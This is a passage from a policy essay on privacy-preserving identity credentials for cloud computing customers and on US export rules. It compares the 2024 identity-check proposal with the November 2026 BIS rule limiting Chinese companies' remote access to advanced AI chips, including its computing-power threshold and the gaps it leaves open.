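Suppose Amina already has an account at a bank in Nairobi, which has checked her passport. She asks the bank for a credential that certifies three facts: the bank has verified her identity, she lives in Kenya, and her name is not on an American sanctions list. Software on her phone uses the credential to prove these facts to the cloud provider without revealing her name. The bank, the provider and BIS would each learn something different:

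| | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (Amina's bank) | Her name, her documents and the fact that she asked for a credential | Where she uses the credential |
| Cloud provider | That a bank it trusts has certified the three facts, and how and when she uses the server | Her name, unless her payment or connection reveals it |
| Regulator (BIS) | Which issuers the provider accepts and how many customers they have certified | Who those customers are |

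The provider would also want to stop a banned customer from coming back under a new name. The software could give Amina a pseudonym that stays the same at this provider but is different at every other one. If she misused her server, the provider could block the pseudonym, and she could not get another by opening a new account with the same credential. Other providers would not recognise her, which would protect her privacy but also help a hacker who moved from one company to the next.

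A credential can also become outdated. If the government added Amina to the sanctions list a week after the bank issued her credential, the provider would not know. To limit this problem, the bank could issue credentials that expired after a few days, and her phone could renew them automatically. She might also sell her credential to a hacker. Tying it to a chip in her phone would make this harder, but she could still rent the server herself and give the hacker the password, as she could with ordinary identity checks.

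Payment is a more basic problem. If Amina pays with a card in her own name, the provider learns who she is, and the credential only saves her from handing over a copy of her passport. That would still be worthwhile, since the provider would have no copy for a thief to steal. To remain anonymous, she would need to pay with something like Chaum's ecash and hide her internet address.

Credentials would give less privacy to Larch, the start-up that wants to train a large model. Very few companies rent 20,000 chips, so Larch would be easy to identify, and the provider would already know its name from the sales negotiations. But an accounting firm could examine Larch's ownership and certify that nobody who owned 25 percent or more of the company was on a restricted list. The provider would then not need the owners' home addresses and passport numbers, which Egan and Heim's scheme would have collected.

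None of this would have satisfied the 2024 proposal. BIS was open to new ways of verifying a foreign customer's details, so a credential could have replaced the passport check, but the provider would still have had to collect the details and keep them on file.

### Eligibility before service and investigation afterwards

Credentials work best for questions that the provider can answer before serving the customer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that under the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, providers might have to verify that buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. A trusted issuer could certify that a customer met this eligibility condition, and the provider would not need to know anything else about the customer's owners. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS's November 2026 rule concerns companies whose headquarters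 or ultimate parent is in certain countries. An issuer could also certify whether a company meets that description.

If someone uses a rented server to attack a hospital, the police want to identify the attacker. The provider could give them a pseudonym and a list of internet addresses. Amina's bank could list everyone to whom it had issued a credential, but could not say which of them had rented the server. The police might have no suspect, even though the credential had worked as intended.

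Chaum's offline coins could expose a double spender because the second payment supplied the remaining numbers needed to identify them. A cyberattack produces nothing comparable. Someone has to decide from the evidence whether a crime has taken place, so the mathematics cannot reveal the culprit automatically.

The alternative is to give an independent trustee the power to reveal names. Amina's phone could encrypt her name so that only the trustee could read it, and prove to the provider that the encrypted name matched her credential. The provider would store the encrypted name without being able to read it. If the police obtained a court order, the trustee would decrypt that one name. This would address several of the objections. A thief who broke into the provider would find only encrypted names, and a foreign reseller could not tell the local police who its customers were.

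But the trustee could identify everyone, and would become a very attractive target for hackers and governments. May would have rejected the arrangement, since he thought digital cash could not be partly traceable. The editor in Cairo might reasonably prefer it to giving her name to a local reseller, although she would have to trust the trustee and the courts that could give it orders.

Hiding the developer's name would defeat much of the purpose of the training reports. A credential could prove that a developer was not on a restricted list, but officials would not know whom to contact if the developer's model looked dangerous.

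## Export rules that ask who is renting the chips

The 2024 proposal stalled, but in 2026 the US government began to require checks on some large cloud customers through export controls, the rules that determine who outside the country may receive American technology. Chip exporters already had to find out who was buying. The new rules also cover people who use the chips over a network without owning them.

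### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), exporters have also needed one to send the chips to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't receive them unless the exporter has a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied.

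In January 2009 BIS advised that its export rules did not cover computing power rented through the cloud, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a foreign customer rented chips, the chips stayed where they were and the customer received only the results of the computing, though in AI training these include the finished model.

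This is why Shenzhen University could spend about $28,000 renting Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rented out chips on a much larger scale. It supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China itself. Diverting chips would break rules that already existed, but BIS's two opinions suggested that renting them out was lawful.

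### Customer lists for H200-class chips

The first of the 2026 measures made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some chips. In a rule published on 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped refusing licences by default for chips below certain limits on speed and memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It would instead consider each application on its merits if the exporter met several conditions.

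The law firm Pillsbury lists some of these conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and no company headquartered in China may control the laboratory. In total, a manufacturer may ship at most half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it has shipped to American customers.

Two further conditions concern anyone who would use the chips remotely. The buyer must have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorised users, and the application must describe them. The exporter must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

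If a cloud company in Hangzhou wanted to buy 5,000 H200s, the American exporter would have to explain how the company vets its customers and name the Chinese customers who would use the chips. Under the 2024 proposal, the names of ordinary customers would have stayed with the provider, so in this respect the US government would learn more under the January rule. The list would also be hard to complete, since a cloud company doesn't know who its customers will be next year. And BIS has no easy way to check how carefully the company applies its procedures, although it can refuse later shipments if it learns that the company lied.

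### The Remote Access Security Act

The January rule covered chips shipped to China, but not chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia or Virginia. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that the existing rules let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

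The bill had still not become law in mid-November; ABC News reported only that it had passed the House. Senators had other proposals, including having Congress review licences for chip sales to China and having the Commerce Department track where AI chips go. By then the administration had decided to act without waiting for Congress.

### The November rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen such a thing before. The 2024 proposal had gone out for public comment first. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that BIS relied on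 a 2018 export control law to skip that step this time. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, while the rule is in force.

The rule regulates the chips themselves rather than remote access to them. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power used in export controls.

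Under export law, people count as knowing something if they are aware that it is highly probable, even if they deliberately avoid learning the facts. A chip dealer that sells to a data center in Malaysia therefore has a good reason to ask who the data center's customers are.

The duty also continues after the sale. Morrison Foerster explains that a data center that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later gives Chinese companies enough computing power to cross the threshold. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of applications, so the rule is not a complete ban.

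Because the rule depends on an export, it appears to leave out chips that have never left the United States. BIS refers to data centers "wherever located", but says in its summary that the new restrictions apply to "overseas data centers". If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody has exported them. Lawler's bill would cover that case more directly, which is one reason it could still matter.

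The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt as long as BIS receives monthly reports.

### A threshold of about 760 chips

To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

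989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory, which is consistent with the January rule's description of it as below 21,000 TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would reach the threshold.

TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, not how much work they do. The thresholds in Egan and Heim's scheme and in Biden's order on AI training counted total operations, so a customer could reach them gradually. Under the November rule, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week is above the threshold, and one that rents 700 for five years is below it. An operator can easily apply this test because it knows, before any work begins, how many chips it has assigned to each customer.

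The threshold is also much lower than the ones safety researchers proposed. Working at 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and more than two years to repeat the training of GPT-4. At October's price of $2.74 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $50,000 a day. Many companies can afford that for a while, and some would use the chips to run existing models for their customers. BIS intended to cover that use, since its explanation refers to "training or running" advanced models.

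Even so, the rule would probably not have stopped Shenzhen University. At $2 per chip-hour, the university's $28,000 would have paid for 760 chips for only 18 hours, so it very likely rented far fewer for longer. The outcome might depend on whether operators count Chinese customers together or separately, and BIS refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity". Twenty small Chinese customers at a data center could cross the threshold if counted together, even though none would alone.

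Operators have to count the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, runs two such buildings and rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in each. That makes 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, so the company needs a licence. But if the customer rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, it has 7,000 chips, possibly without anyone needing a licence. The customer would have trouble using them all for one training run, and if it connected the sites itself, they might count as linked. It could still use the chips for separate experiments or to run finished models.

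Unless operators share information, as Heim and colleagues had proposed, each of the ten sees only its own 700 chips.

### Parent companies instead of people

The 2024 proposal and the November rule both make companies find out about their customers for the government, but they ask different questions:

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must establish | Whether the customer is foreign and, if so, exactly who they are | Whether the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country |
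| Minimum size | None for identity checks | More than 12,000,000 TPP at one data center or several linked ones |
| What happens next | The customer gets service once the provider has verified them | The provider needs a licence to continue above the threshold |
| What BIS receives | Yearly totals, and named reports on AI training | Licence applications, and reports on some chip exports |

For most people, the November rule is far less intrusive. Amina, the student in Nairobi, can rent her server without showing anyone a passport, and the editor in Cairo can run her website under a false name if her provider allows it. The rule also applies regardless of employees' nationality. A Chinese engineer at a Singaporean company whose parent is not in a listed country can use as many chips as the company rents. The location of a large company's headquarters is usually public anyway.

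BIS says data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. The bank rules and the 2024 proposal set the threshold for owners at 25 percent, but BIS's summary mentions no minimum. Suppose Larch, the American start-up, rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia and has an investor in Shanghai with 5 percent of its shares. Larch has no Chinese parent, so its provider needs no licence to serve it. But the provider would have to find out about the investor to be sure of this, and might ask for her name, address and passport.

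An operator also has to keep its customer information up to date. If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean company that rents 2,000 chips, the customer's ultimate parent changes, although its name, staff and use of the chips may stay the same. Banks must also know who owns their corporate customers, but they can still serve a company after a foreigner buys it. A data center could have to get a licence or cut the customer off after such a sale.

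The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos on social media. The exemption affects privacy because an operator needs to know what customers are using the chips for. The operator could accept the customer's word, but then a Chinese company could train a language model and call it a recommender. Or it could monitor the customer's computing for signs of other uses, and sometimes question honest customers by mistake.

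A licence application presumably has to name the Chinese customer, which could bring an American cloud provider into conflict with the Stored Communications Act. But the customer's consent is more plausible here than under the 2024 proposal, because a customer that wants the licence has a clear reason to agree to be named.

### Large training runs outside the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security is concerned about AI systems that could help develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. Safety researchers worry about some of the same abilities, but under the rule, the danger depends on who would control the system. A British company could rent 50,000 chips in Norway to train the world's most capable model without applying for a licence or telling anyone, while a provider would need a licence to rent 800 chips to a Chinese airline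 for answering customers' questions.

The rule also doesn't cover American developers, apart from the export reports. This leaves out most of the companies that train leading models, including those Heim and colleagues wanted providers to identify. The training reports in the 2024 proposal also left out American developers, but they would at least have covered foreign developers from every country.

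BIS could attach safety conditions to individual licences. It might allow a Chinese company to rent 5,000 chips if the provider reported how the company used them, which would give officials some of the information Egan and Heim wanted. But the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models at all, so BIS may not grant many licences for that training.

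The same rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days and nobody ever enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, this removes an export control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The change makes little immediate difference because the category was never used. But together with the new rule about who may rent 760 chips, it suggests that the administration's priority is to keep computing power away from China, more than to keep track of dangerous models.

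An identity check designed for rivalry with China also depends on relations between the two countries. The administration made it easier to sell H200s to China in January, then made it harder to rent them abroad in November. It released the November rule the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If officials can postpone controls to protect a trade truce, they might also relax them in a trade deal, however dangerous the models involved are.

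### Early reactions

Supporters in Congress saw the rule as a way to compete with China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He expected the rule to protect the country's lead in the AI race. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

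Companies reacted quickly. By 4 December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and banks had put related loans on hold. Some of this business may resume once companies have licences. But the figure is more than 70 times BIS's highest estimate of the yearly cost of the 2024 proposal for identity checks, which would have affected far more customers.

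Morrison Foerster was more concerned about legal uncertainty. It advised companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how to add up linked sites. It also called "contestable" some of BIS's claims about the legal status of data centers that had served Chinese companies before the rule existed. The operators of those data centers could point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

AI safety groups' views of the rule are less clear, and their earlier proposals differed. The fellow at the Center for a New American Security who wrote about Shenzhen University wanted stricter checks on remote users. Egan and Heim had opposed cutting off most Chinese customers, and by their reasoning the November rule could reduce what the US government knows. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may now train their models in China and use foreign data centers mainly to run them.

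They may have the chips to do so. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips. The estimate comes from a single firm, but even a tenth as many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, with no cloud provider to identify the customer.
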